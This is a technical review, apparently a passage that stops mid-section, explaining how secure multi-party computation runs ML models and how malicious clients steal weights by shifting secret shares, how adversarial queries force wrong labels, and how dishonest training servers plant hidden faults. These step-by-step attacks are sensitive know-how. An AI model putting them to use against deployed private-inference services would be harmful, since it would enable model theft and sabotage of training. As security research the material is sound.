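# Security vulnerabilities of secure multi-party computation in machine-learning pipelines

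## How secure multi-party computation trains and runs a model

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. In machine learning it has two main uses. Private inference runs a trained model without revealing the input to the model's owner or the model to the input's owner. Private training fits a model to data that no computing party sees in full.

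Cryptographers worked out the theory of secure multi-party computation (MPC) in the 1980s. The first commercial use is usually considered to be a much later auction of Danish sugar-beet contracts, in which farmers did not want the country's only beet processor to see their bids (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, 2018). Machine learning raises the same privacy problem in far larger computations. Researchers have since found ways to steal models, recover data and falsify results in systems that use MPC. Most of these attacks exploit an ordinary step of the computation, so this section describes those steps first.

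### Who computes, and for whom

Private inference usually involves two parties, a client with an input and a server with a model. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), an early system whose design later ones still follow, gives the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal images. If the hospital publishes the network, it can no longer charge for it, and the weights may reveal something about the patients in the training data. If it runs an ordinary web service, it receives strangers' medical images, which it may not want because of legal liability. With MPC, only the client gets the diagnosis, and the hospital learns nothing about the image. Newer systems handle longer inputs such as contracts and medical records, but slowly. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) needed 77.3 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to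 run a 12-layer language model over 2,048 tokens.

Private training more often relies on a small group of servers, typically two to four. The data owners split their records into pieces, send each server its pieces and take no further part. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) calls this outsourced MPC. Its privacy depends on the servers not pooling what they hold, so organisers look for operators with separate interests. An Estonian study used the same arrangement for statistics rather than machine learning, linking education and tax records. Its three servers represented the state information system authority, the finance ministry and the company Cybernetica.

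In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train on their own data and send a model update to one server, which adds the updates together. Secure aggregation is the MPC protocol that lets the server see only the sum. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Machine Learning*, Zhou, Tofigh and colleagues class this as a server-aided system because the data holders do most of the computing themselves.

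### Secret shares

Most of these systems store every number as secret shares, random-looking pieces that reveal the number only when enough of them are combined. In the simplest version, additive sharing, the pieces add up to the secret modulo some fixed number. To share the secret 5 modulo 16, the owner draws a random number between 0 and 15, say 11, and gives it to one party. The other party gets 10, because 11 + 10 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. A party that sees only the 10 learns nothing about the secret, because each secret from 0 to 15 matches exactly one value of the missing share, and all sixteen values are equally likely. Real systems use a much larger modulus, such as 2⁶⁴.

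Parties can add secret-shared numbers without communicating. Suppose two parties work modulo 16 and hold 5 as the shares 11 and 10, and 3 as the shares 1 and 2. The first party computes 11 + 1 = 12 and the second computes 10 + 2 = 12. These new shares add up to 24, which is 8 modulo 16, the sum of 5 and 3. The parties can also multiply a shared number by a public constant without communicating, because each multiplies its own share by the constant.

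A party can change the secret by altering its own share. Suppose the party with 11 secretly adds 3. Its share becomes 14, and 14 + 10 = 24, which is 8 modulo 16, so the secret changes from 5 to 8. The other party cannot detect this, because its 10 is also a valid share of 8. The cheating party knows only that the secret went up by 3, not its value before or after. This is the simplest additive attack. Jagielski and colleagues define the attack for multiplication, where the adversary picks an error ε without knowing x or y and the product becomes xy + ε. They note that it works against nearly all protocols designed for parties who follow the rules, and that some of those protocols have no other weakness. A large enough ε makes a later comparison come out positive whatever the secret was, and a malicious client can use such shifts to steal a model during private inference.

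Another way to share a secret is Shamir's scheme, in which the secret is the value of a random polynomial at zero and each party holds the value at a different nonzero point. If the polynomial is a straight line, any two parties can recover the secret because two points determine the line, but a single party learns nothing about it. Polynomials of higher degree require more parties to recover the secret. Three-server systems often use replicated sharing, in which the owner splits the secret into three additive shares and gives each server a different pair, so any two servers can reconstruct it.

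### Multiplying shared numbers

Multiplication is harder because the product of two sums contains cross terms, such as x₁y₂, whose factors are held by different parties. Beaver introduced the standard solution in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, published in the early 1990s. Before the inputs arrive, the parties obtain shares of three random numbers a, b and c, where c = ab, now known as a Beaver triple. A trusted dealer can distribute these shares, or the parties can generate them together using more computationally demanding cryptography.

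To multiply x by y, the parties open two masked values, d = x − a and e = y − b. Opening means that they send each other their shares and add them up, so both now know d and e. Then they compute

z = c + db + ea + de.

This equals xy, because x = a + d and y = b + e, and multiplying out (a + d)(b + e) gives ab + db + ea + de. Since d and e are public by now, each party can work out its share of z alone, and one of the two adds the public term de. With x = 5 and y = 3, modulo 16:

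| Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 11 | 10 |
| y = 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 7 | 12 | 11 |
| b = 9 | 3 | 6 |
| c = 63 = 15 | 8 | 7 |
| z = 15 | 6 | 9 |

With d = 14 and e = 10, the first party computes 8 + 14·3 + 10·12 + 14·10 = 310, which is 6 modulo 16. The second computes 7 + 14·6 + 10·11 = 201, which is 9 modulo 16.

The opened values reveal nothing as long as a and b are random and fresh. If the parties used the same a to mask x and later x′, anyone could subtract one opened value from the other and learn x − x′. Each triple can therefore be used for only one multiplication, and a large network needs an enormous number of them.

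With replicated sharing, the three servers don't need triples. The product xy is the sum of nine terms xᵢyⱼ, and because each server holds two shares of each number, it can compute three of these terms by itself. Each server adds a random mask to the sum of its three terms before passing the result to a neighbour. The three masks sum to zero, so they cancel in the product. In *Is MPC Secure?*, Lin, Du and colleagues set out this protocol in full and found that a well-known library's code left out the masks.

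Neural networks compute with fractions, but shares are whole numbers, so MPC systems use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a set number of bits reserved for the fractional part. With eight fractional bits, for example, 1.5 is stored as 384 (1.5 × 2⁸). Multiplying two such numbers gives a result with sixteen fractional bits, so the parties have to drop eight of them. This step, called truncation, has itself caused security problems.

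### One layer of a network

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function in the systems described here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The parties can do the matrix multiplication using the additions and multiplications described above. ReLU is harder because it depends on the sign of a number, which neither party can determine from its own share.

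Juvekar and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, for the matrix multiplication and a garbled circuit for the ReLU. A garbled circuit is an encrypted circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates without seeing the values inside it.

1. The client encrypts its input x under its own key and sends it to the server.
2. The server multiplies the ciphertext by its weights W. It now holds an encryption of v = Wx, which it cannot read.
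3. The server adds a random vector r inside the encryption and sends the result back. The client decrypts v + r, which looks random. The client's v + r and the server's −r are additive shares of v.
4. The two feed their shares into a garbled circuit that adds them, applies ReLU and masks the answer with fresh randomness from the server. They end up with shares of ReLU(v).
5. The client encrypts its new share, the server adds its own inside the encryption, and the next layer starts from there.

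The server builds the garbled circuit in step 4 gate by gate. For each wire, it picks two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it prepares a table with four rows, one for each combination of inputs, and in each row it encrypts the correct output key under the corresponding pair of input keys. For an AND gate, three rows contain the output key for 0 and one contains the key for 1. The server shuffles the rows and sends the table to the client. The client has one key per input wire, so it can open exactly one row, and the key inside lets it continue to the next gate without knowing which bit the key stands for. The client gets the keys for its own input bits through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender does not learn which.

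Systems combine homomorphic encryption with garbled circuits because a layer can need far more multiplications than ReLUs. A fully connected layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, for example, needs a million multiplications but only a thousand ReLUs. Garbled circuits require little computation, but the server must send a table for every gate, which is manageable for a thousand ReLUs but impractical for a million multiplications. Homomorphic encryption handles one large linear step well but becomes very slow when many multiplications must be done in sequence. On a small digit-recognition network, Juvekar and colleagues measured a runtime of 30 milliseconds for their combined system, against 297.5 seconds for CryptoNets, an earlier system that used homomorphic encryption throughout and had to replace ReLU with squaring.

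*Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) cut the waiting time by a further factor of 22, largely by doing expensive work before the client's request. As *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) explains, the client sends an encrypted random vector r before it has any input. The server chooses its own random vector s and returns an encryption of Wr − s. When the input x arrives, the client sends x − r unencrypted, and the server computes W(x − r) + s with ordinary arithmetic. The two results add up to Wx, so the parties hold shares of it and can go straight to the garbled circuit, which the server has also sent in advance.

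Systems for Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use the same division. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes the large matrix products under homomorphic encryption and switches to shares for softmax, layer normalisation and the activation function.

Groups of servers that train a model often skip homomorphic encryption and work on shares throughout. They compute ReLU(v) as b·v, where b is a shared bit that equals 1 if v is at least zero. To get b, they convert the shares of v into shares of its individual bits and run a comparison circuit on them. A training step is a chain of such operations. In Jagielski and colleagues' version of logistic regression, the servers multiply the example x by the weights and add the bias, apply the sigmoid function to get a probability, subtract the true label to get an error F, and multiply F by x to get the gradient.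 The weight update only subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so each server does that alone. The sigmoid is slow to compute on shares, so many systems approximate it with a few straight lines, which requires two more comparisons.

### What a proof of security promises

Cryptographers define security by comparing two worlds, because nobody would know when a list of forbidden events was complete. In the ideal world, every party gives its input to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the function and returns the outputs. The description of what the trusted party computes and reveals is called the ideal functionality. In the real world, there is no trusted party, and the parties run the protocol themselves. The protocol is secure if anything an adversary can achieve in the real world could also be achieved in the ideal world.

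Evans and colleagues define security formally in terms of a party's view, which consists of its input, its random choices and every message it received. A protocol is secure against parties who follow the rules if an algorithm called the simulator, given only the corrupted parties' inputs and outputs, can produce fake views that no efficient test can tell from real ones, even alongside the honest parties' outputs. Anything an adversary could work out from the messages, it could then also work out from those inputs and outputs alone. In Beaver multiplication, the opened values d and e are uniformly random whatever x and y are, so the simulator can fake them by drawing two random numbers.

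Designers also use the ideal functionality to specify what the protocol is allowed to reveal. In *Gazelle*, it hides the weights and filter sizes but reveals the number of layers and the size of each. In *FESC*, Zhu and colleagues give the server no output but allow both parties to learn the architecture, the sequence length, message sizes, the timing that follows from a fixed schedule, and whether the run was aborted.

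A protocol's security guarantee depends on the kind of adversary it assumes. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol and tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious one may deviate in any way. Adding 3 to a share is a deviation, so a proof of security against semi-honest parties does not cover that attack. Proving malicious security requires a simulator for every possible cheating strategy, and protocols that achieve it need more computation and communication. For that reason, most research on private machine learning assumes semi-honest parties, according to the systematic review *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), which nevertheless describes the malicious model as more realistic.

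Security also depends on how many parties are corrupted. An honest majority means that more than half of the parties are uncorrupted. Three servers using replicated sharing need an honest majority because any two of them can reconstruct every shared value. Two-party protocols, such as those between a client and a server, have to work with a dishonest majority because one corrupted party is already half of the total.

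With an honest majority and suitable communication channels, a protocol can guarantee output, meaning that cheating parties cannot stop the others from getting their results. With only two parties, one learns the result first and, if malicious, can stop responding before the other gets it. Protocols for this case usually offer security with abort, under which cheating may end the computation but cannot make an honest party accept a wrong result. Evans and colleagues add that whether an honest party aborts must not depend on that party's own input. Otherwise, an adversary could cheat in a way that fails only for certain inputs and learn about the party's input from whether it aborts.

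A correct proof does not settle which kind of adversary to assume. Defenders of the semi-honest assumption argue that an established company would not risk its reputation by cheating, but this holds only if cheating can be detected. Jagielski and colleagues constructed attacks on private training that they say carry essentially no risk of detection. The assumption may still be reasonable among parties who trust each other's conduct and mainly fear that someone will later break into their storage, but that is a judgement about the parties.

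A protocol's security proof does not cover the program that implements it. Lin and colleagues tested 29 protocol implementations from three widely used MPC frameworks and found that 12 leaked data, in some cases enough to reconstruct the raw inputs.

Finally, the output itself may reveal private data. If two people use a flawless protocol to compute their average salary, each can work out the other's exact salary. A trained model or a long series of predictions contains much more information than an average, and the ideal functionality reveals it by design. Participants can also submit false data to make the output more revealing, since even a trusted party would accept it. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) excludes such forged inputs from its threat model and describes this as in line with related work.

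## Malicious clients that steal a model during private inference

Most private inference systems protect the server's model only against clients that follow the protocol. A client that deviates from it can recover the model's weights, often with far fewer queries than it would need against an ordinary web service. The client can then use the model without paying, search for inputs that cause it to make errors, or try to reconstruct records from the training data.

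*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that lets a malicious client steal the model, and a protocol that prevents it. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) shows that the theft is possible even if the service returns only a class label. Both attacks work because a party can change a secret-shared number by changing its own share.

### How a client takes control of the activations

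In hybrid protocols such as Gazelle and Delphi, the client holds a share of every number that enters or leaves a ReLU. If the client adds δ to its share of a hidden value v before feeding that share into the garbled circuit, the circuit computes ReLU(v + δ). If the client then adds δ′ to its share of the result, the next layer receives ReLU(v + δ) + δ′.

The server cannot detect either change, because the mechanisms that protect the client's privacy also hide the cheating. Oblivious transfer hides the client's inputs to the circuit, and encryption hides the share that the client sends back. In Delphi, the client sends some shares unencrypted, but a random mask covers them, so a shifted share looks as random as a correct one.

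The client can overwrite v without knowing it. Suppose hidden values in this network always lie between −100 and 100. The client subtracts 1,000 from its share, so the ReLU receives a negative number and returns 0. The client then adds 1 to its share of the output, which makes the activation 1. It can set any activation to any value this way, whatever image it submitted. With eight fractional bits, adding 1 means adding 256 to the share. The shifts have to stay well below the modulus, because a negative number that is too large in magnitude wraps around and becomes positive.

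Now suppose the last layer has two inputs, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 4, and that the service returns the raw score. The client needs three queries to learn all three numbers:

| Activations the client sets | Score it receives | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | bias = 4 |
| (1, 0) | 7 | weight on the first input = 7 − 4 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | weight on the second input = 2 − 4 = −2 |

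A real classifier returns one score per class, and each class has its own weights. Setting one activation to 1 therefore reveals that activation's weight for every class at once. If a last layer has 512 inputs and 1,000 classes, the client needs 513 queries to learn more than half a million parameters.

### Working back to the first layer

To extract the preceding layer, the client has to see hidden values that a ReLU would normally erase. For example, a ReLU replaces −2 with 0, so the client would learn only that the value was not positive.

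Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain in their slides for the *Muse* conference talk how the client bypasses the ReLU. The client adds a large number before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. With a shift of 1,000, the value −2 becomes 998, passes through the ReLU unchanged and returns to −2. The ReLU then has no effect, so the part of the network behind it is just a system of linear equations.

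In the example above, call the two values that enter the last ReLUs v₁ and v₂. The client already knows the final weights and bias. It lets v₁ through with the matching shifts and forces the other activation to 0, so it receives the score 3v₁ + 4. If the score is −2, then v₁ = −2. The client can now treat v₁ as the network's output. It sets the activations that feed into v₁ to all zeros to get the bias, then sets one at a time to 1 to get the weights. After doing the same for v₂, it moves back another layer.

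If the service returns ten scores, the client can usually let ten hidden values through together and solve ten equations for them. Chen and Fan therefore put the attack at 1/n queries per parameter, where n is the number of classes. The client needs to know the number of layers and the size of each, which protocols such as Gazelle reveal.

Srinivasan and colleagues list SecureML, MiniONN, Gazelle, EzPC, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 as examples of protocols their attack works on. All keep intermediate values as additive shares and require the client to take part at every layer. A client cannot attack this way if the whole network runs inside one garbled circuit or entirely under homomorphic encryption, because it never handles an intermediate value, but those designs are less efficient. The researchers released their software, mc2-project's *Muse*, which includes scripts for the extraction attack.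 They warn that the software is an academic prototype and not ready for production.

### Comparison with black-box extraction

An attacker can also steal a model by choosing inputs and studying the outputs, without tampering with the protocol. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) introduced the black-box attack that Lehmkuhl and colleagues used for comparison.

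An attacker can extract a ReLU network's weights by searching for bends in its output. As the input changes gradually, the output changes along a straight line until some neuron switches between negative and positive, where the line bends. At each bend, the change in slope along a given input reveals that neuron's weight on that input, up to a scaling factor. Once the attacker has the first layer, it can calculate that layer's effect and repeat the search on the next. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵.

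Finding the bends takes many queries, but a client that can set activations directly doesn't need to search for them. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack used 22 to 312 times fewer queries. The black-box results suggest where this range comes from. In the table, 784-32-1 stands for a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. The last column gives the number of queries per parameter.

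| Network | Parameters | Black-box queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | about 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | about 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | about 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | about 228,000 | 206 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,536 | 312 |

These networks have a single output, so shifting shares should take about one query per parameter. If so, the last column also shows the advantage over the black-box attack, which runs from 24 to 312, the same range as on Srinivasan and colleagues' slides. The advantage is largest for small networks with several layers, because the black-box attack needs many queries relative to their size.

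Two sources report that tampering reaches deeper networks than the black-box attack, but how much deeper is less clear. Srinivasan and colleagues say they tested networks 100 times deeper than those in the black-box work and with 60 times as many parameters, or about six million if they were counting from the largest network in the table. Chen and Fan's comparison gives a maximum depth of ten layers for the *Muse* attack and four for the black-box attack, a factor of 2.5.

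Tampering also lets a client copy the model more exactly than a black-box attacker can. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A black-box attacker can't tell the two versions apart, so it can at best recover a model that behaves identically. A client that sets activations itself can measure each layer separately and recover the exact values the server stores.

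Black-box methods have improved since this comparison. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, the attacks from 2020 and 2024 together showed that an attacker could recover all the weights and biases of a ReLU network with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, found that private inference can make black-box theft easier. Its fixed-point numbers wrap around when they get too large, which causes sudden jumps in the output. Zhang and colleagues used these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activation functions, which have no bends to search for. They also cut the number of queries needed to find the neurons' signs, one step of the attack, by 30% to 74%. The figure of 22 to 312 therefore describes the advantage over the methods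 of 2020, and the advantage over current methods is probably smaller.

### Stealing a model from class labels alone

A service can hide its scores and return only the winning class. The three-query example above then fails, because the client can no longer read off 4, 7 and 2. Chen and Fan's attack, SEEK, gets around this by using the returned class to test whether a hidden value has changed.

The client first creates a tie between two classes. It finds two sets of shifts that lead to different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until two classes have almost the same score. Because the client can also shift the final scores before the protocol picks the highest, it can check for a tie with two queries, raising one class's score slightly in the first and the other's in the second. If the classes are tied, the class it raised wins each time. If something has disturbed the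 tie, the same class normally wins both times.

The client then picks a hidden value y and applies shifts that leave the rest of the network undisturbed only if y has a particular sign and size.

1. It subtracts 1 from y before the ReLU. If y is zero or negative, the ReLU returns 0 as before and the tie survives. If y is positive, the output changes and the tie breaks. The client now knows the sign.
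2. If y is negative, the client adds larger and larger amounts before the ReLU. For y = −1.5, adding 1 changes nothing, because the ReLU still receives a negative number. Adding 2 makes the ReLU return 0.5, and the tie breaks. The breaking point is at 1.5, which gives y = −1.5.
3. If y is positive, the client subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount afterwards. For y = 2.5 and an amount of 2, the ReLU returns 0.5 and the client restores it to 2.5. With an amount of 3, the ReLU returns 0 and the client ends up with 3 instead of 2.5. The tie breaks once the amount passes 2.5.

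The client finds the breaking point by binary search, with up to two queries at each step to check the tie, so SEEK needs dozens of queries for each parameter. Hardware attackers use the same idea in safe-error attacks, where they disturb one step of a chip's computation and watch whether the result changes.

Once the client can measure hidden values, it finds the weights as before. Suppose y is −1.5 when all the activations feeding into it are 0, and 2.5 when only the first is 1. Then the bias is −1.5 and the first weight is 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so the client can make the same value appear at many positions and shift them all together. A wrong guess then has a bigger effect on the scores, which makes the measurement more accurate.

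The last layer has no ReLU after it, and a label depends only on which score is highest. SEEK can therefore recover only the differences between the classes' weights in that layer, which are enough to reproduce every label.

Chen and Fan tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The attack needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 536 million for the whole network. The average relative error was 0.0044% for weights and 0.0007% for biases. Errors tended to be larger in layers nearer the output, because a change there sometimes moves both tied scores by nearly the same amount and the client doesn't notice that the tie should have broken. Repeating the measurement from a different tie helps reduce these errors.

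An attacker can extract each layer without knowing the others, so errors in one layer do not carry over to the next, and several clients can work on different layers at once. Chen and Fan expect the method to work with other activation functions made of straight segments, and with some that are only partly straight. They also concluded that shuffling the values in a layer to protect the model would increase the attacker's work only by a constant factor. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes weight extraction from shuffled layers in language models.

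### Changing a prediction

A malicious client may want a particular answer rather than the model. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a face-recognition system to accept them as an administrator. The attack targets systems that run the entire network under homomorphic encryption. The client sends one ciphertext and receives one back, so it has no intermediate shares to alter. It cheats only in its choice of input, and would get the same answers from a trusted party running the same model.

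The client starts with a normal image and makes small changes one at a time, first to broad patterns and then to finer detail. It keeps a change if the score for the correct class goes down, and otherwise tries the opposite change. Changes to broad patterns are more likely to work, so the attack makes them larger.

Xue and colleagues state that this takes 3 to 8 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks, but their detailed results show a much smaller saving. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, forcing a chosen wrong label took 201.5 queries on average, a third fewer than the 301.6 and 302.4 for two earlier attacks. When any wrong label would do, the new attack averaged 99.8 queries and the earlier ones 100.1 and 101.6. The researchers capped the attacks at 300 queries per image for a chosen label and 100 for any wrong label. The earlier attacks' averages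 are close to those caps, so they may understate how many queries those attacks need. The improvement in success rate is clearer, as the new attack forced the chosen label 94% of the time, against 72% and 74% for the earlier ones.

One defence adds random noise to the scores, so that the client often misjudges whether a change helped. The model is also trained with noise so that it keeps its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the client's success rate at producing a chosen wrong label to 8%, but a client that would accept any wrong label still succeeded 37% of the time. The defended model classified 74.6% of unaltered images correctly.

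A client can weaken the defence by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. With three repeats, the client's success rate for a chosen label doubled to 16%. On a set of retinal images, two repeats raised it from 11% to 28%. More repeats worked less well, but the experiment fixed the total number of queries, so each repeat left the client with fewer changes to try. A client that could send more queries would not face that trade-off.

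Xue and colleagues propose using noise whose average is not zero, which brought the attack's success rate back down to 9% in their test. It is unclear why this would work in general, since the client subtracts one score from another, and if the noise has the same average in both, that average cancels. Their alternative is to add the noise one layer earlier, but this reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 70.8%, and 14% of attacks still succeeded.

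Noise of this size would not stop a client from stealing weights from a hybrid protocol either. A client that controls the activations can set one to 1,000 instead of 1, which makes the weight's effect on the score a thousand times larger while the noise stays the same.

### When the server helps the client

The attacks so far assume that the server belongs to the model's owner. But some owners rent computing power from another company and encrypt the model so that this company can't read it. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the Silver Platter attack, a way to steal the model in this arrangement that requires the computing company and the client to collude.

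The client and the model's owner each encrypt their data under their own key, and the server computes on both. Decrypting the result takes both keys, so the owner provides a partial decryption and the client combines it with its own to read the prediction. A dishonest server can send back the encrypted weights in place of the encrypted prediction. The owner can't see what the ciphertext contains, so it unknowingly helps the client decrypt the model. If the weights fill several ciphertexts, the server repeats the substitution on later queries.

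The client and server must collude to carry out this attack, because the server can't decrypt anything and the client doesn't choose what the server returns. The attack is therefore no threat when the owner runs the server. For cases where someone else runs it, Sperling and Kulkarni propose hiding test calculations among the real ones, so that the owner can check the result before helping to decrypt it.

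### Query limits and identified customers

A company might reasonably doubt that anyone would steal its model this way, since it could limit how many queries each customer makes and might deal only with customers it knows.

How well a query limit works depends on what the service returns. If ResNet-18 returned the scores for all 1,000 classes, a client could extract it with about 11,700 queries at Chen and Fan's rate of 1/n queries per parameter, which would take twelve days at a limit of 1,000 queries a day. If the service returned only labels, SEEK's 536 million queries would take almost 1,500 years under the same limit. At one cent each, they would cost over five million dollars, far more than training a network of that size. The estimate for scores assumes that the *Muse* attack stays accurate in a network this deep, and Chen and Fan identify numerical errors as a weakness of methods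 that work through many layers. Hiding the scores and limiting queries together protect a large model quite well against a single customer.

An attacker can get around a query limit by opening more accounts. Since SEEK treats each layer independently, a thousand accounts could divide the work and finish in about a year and a half. An attacker may also need only part of the model. Many companies retrain only the last layer of a public network, so that layer is the only secret. As calculated above, a service that returns scores would reveal a last layer with 512 inputs in 513 queries, and few query limits would be low enough to prevent this.

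Knowing the customers helps if they have something to lose and the company can tell when one of them cheats. A hospital that normally submits thirty scans a day would stand out if it suddenly sent thousands. But a patient attacker could stay close to the normal volume, and the server has no other sign to look for because it sees only encrypted or masked data. An ordinary web service can inspect the inputs and block customers who send strange ones. The customer may also be unaware of the theft if someone else has broken into its computer.

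Services open to the public have less protection. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that clients are numerous, have different incentives and can easily remain anonymous, whereas there is only one server. In *SIMC 2.0*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) likewise consider it reasonable to trust a server run by a reputable company, but unrealistic to expect thousands of arbitrary clients to follow the protocol. Assuming semi-honest clients is therefore easiest to justify for a small group of known institutions that receive only labels, and hardest for a public service that returns scores.

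Lehmkuhl and colleagues' protocol and SIMC, a more efficient one by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, defend against malicious clients by letting the server check that the client has not altered its shares. However, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) found in *CRISP* that SIMC could expose the values inside the network if a developer combined it with certain optimisations of garbled circuits.

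## Malicious servers that tamper with private training

A semi-honest protocol for private training does not stop a server from adding errors to the computation. Jagielski and colleagues showed how a dishonest server can use such errors to plant a hidden fault in the model or find out whose records it was trained on. In many of their experiments, the model's accuracy barely changed, so the other parties would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

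A malicious server in private training is more constrained than a malicious client in private inference, though both shift hidden values in similar ways. The client gets an answer to every query and can use it to choose the next shift. The server can't see the training data or the weights and gets no feedback until training ends, so it has to choose errors that work whatever the hidden values are.

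### The reputation argument

The claim that established companies would not risk their reputation by cheating assumes that tampering with training would damage the model enough for the other parties to notice when they checked it on test data. Jagielski and colleagues set out to test this assumption.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) considers companies and institutions that would cheat if they could get away with it but could not risk the embarrassment of exposure. It calls them covert adversaries and presents protocols in which the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, the deterrence factor, which might be one half. This chance of detection means that fear of exposure can keep a company honest. A semi-honest protocol has no such check, so any deterrent has to come from outside it.

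In *On Deploying Secure Computing*, Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe a Google system that measures how much people who saw an advertisement later spent with the advertiser. They chose semi-honest security after considering the companies' incentives to cheat, their trust in each other, and outside controls such as contracts and code audits. They also valued its protection against data breaches, since the logs of a semi-honest protocol reveal nothing beyond the agreed output. But their system outputs only a count and a sum, which leave much less room for hidden manipulation than a trained model does.

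In 2020, the four researchers who later published the training attacks were inclined to think that semi-honest protocols might be enough. In *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*, Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues suggested training with an efficient semi-honest protocol and then testing the finished model's accuracy with a protocol that resists cheating. They thought a malicious server could easily spoil the model but would find it much harder to break privacy.

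One of their own experiments had already pointed to a weakness in this plan. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and added errors during training that made it classify a zero as a one whenever a particular pixel was altered. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. On ordinary images, the tampered model was right 99.9% of the time and the untampered model 99.1%, so the tampered model would have done slightly better on an accuracy test. Accuracy did not suffer because the pixel hardly varies among ordinary images, so its weight has almost no effect on how they are classified. Escudero and colleagues proposed transforming the data beforehand to remove directions in which it hardly varies, but had not found an efficient way to do that under MPC.

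### How a server falsifies a single operation

Jagielski and colleagues allowed their attacker only additive attacks, which turn a product xy into xy + ε. With replicated sharing, for example, a dishonest server adds ε to its part of the product, keeps the altered version and passes the same one to its neighbour. Because the copies agree, the servers hold valid shares of a wrong number, and a later check that the shares match would not detect the error.

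A malicious server has more control over comparisons, because a comparison returns a single bit. The last step of a comparison is an AND gate, which is a multiplication modulo 2, so the server can flip the result by adding 1 to it. Flipping alone doesn't let the server choose the result, because it doesn't know what the result was. To force a particular result, the server first adds a large number Δ to the value being compared, which makes that value almost certainly positive, then flips the result if needed. It can add Δ whenever the value is the output of a multiplication, as most values in a neural network are.

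ReLU multiplies a value x by the result of a comparison, so the server has several ways to falsify it:

| What the server does | What ReLU returns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | x if x is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Flips the comparison | x if x is negative, otherwise 0 |
| Adds Δ to x | x + Δ |
| Subtracts Δ from x | 0 |
| Subtracts Δ from x and flips the comparison | x − Δ |

The sigmoid is also vulnerable. A common piecewise-linear approximation returns 0 for scores below −½, the score plus ½ for scores between −½ and ½, and 1 for higher scores. The protocol uses two comparisons to select the segment. Suppose the score is 0.2, so the correct probability is 0.7. The server adds 10, which moves the score into the top segment, and flips the result of the comparison that tests whether the score is at most ½. The protocol then applies the middle segment's formula to 10.2 and returns 10.7 as the probability.

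Some systems are even easier to attack because they calculate the sigmoid directly from exponentials or use softmax, its equivalent for more than two classes. Both functions end in a division, which the protocol carries out by multiplying by a reciprocal, so the server can add any number to the result.

The server can sometimes set a value exactly. One method of computing exponentials ends by multiplying the result by a bit that is 0 if the input was extremely negative and 1 otherwise. Because the bit is nearly always 1 in practice, the server can flip it to 0 without knowing the input. This makes the product 0, and the server then adds a constant c, so the protocol returns c.

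### From single errors to the gradient

In logistic regression, the servers turn the score of an example x into a probability P, subtract the label y to get the error F = P − y, and multiply F by x to get the gradient for the weights. The gradient for the bias is F.

For an example with features (2, 1) and label 1, a model with weights (0.5, −1) and bias 0 gives a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 and an error of −0.5. The gradient for the weights is therefore (−1, −0.5). Subtracting it raises both weights, which moves the model towards the correct label.

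In **gradient shifting**, the server adds its error when the protocol multiplies F by x. Each entry of the weight gradient comes from a separate multiplication, so the server can add a different number to each. If it adds (0, 3), the gradient changes from (−1, −0.5) to (−1, 2.5). The server knows only the difference, not the old or new gradient. It can't shift the bias gradient this way, because that entry doesn't come from a multiplication.

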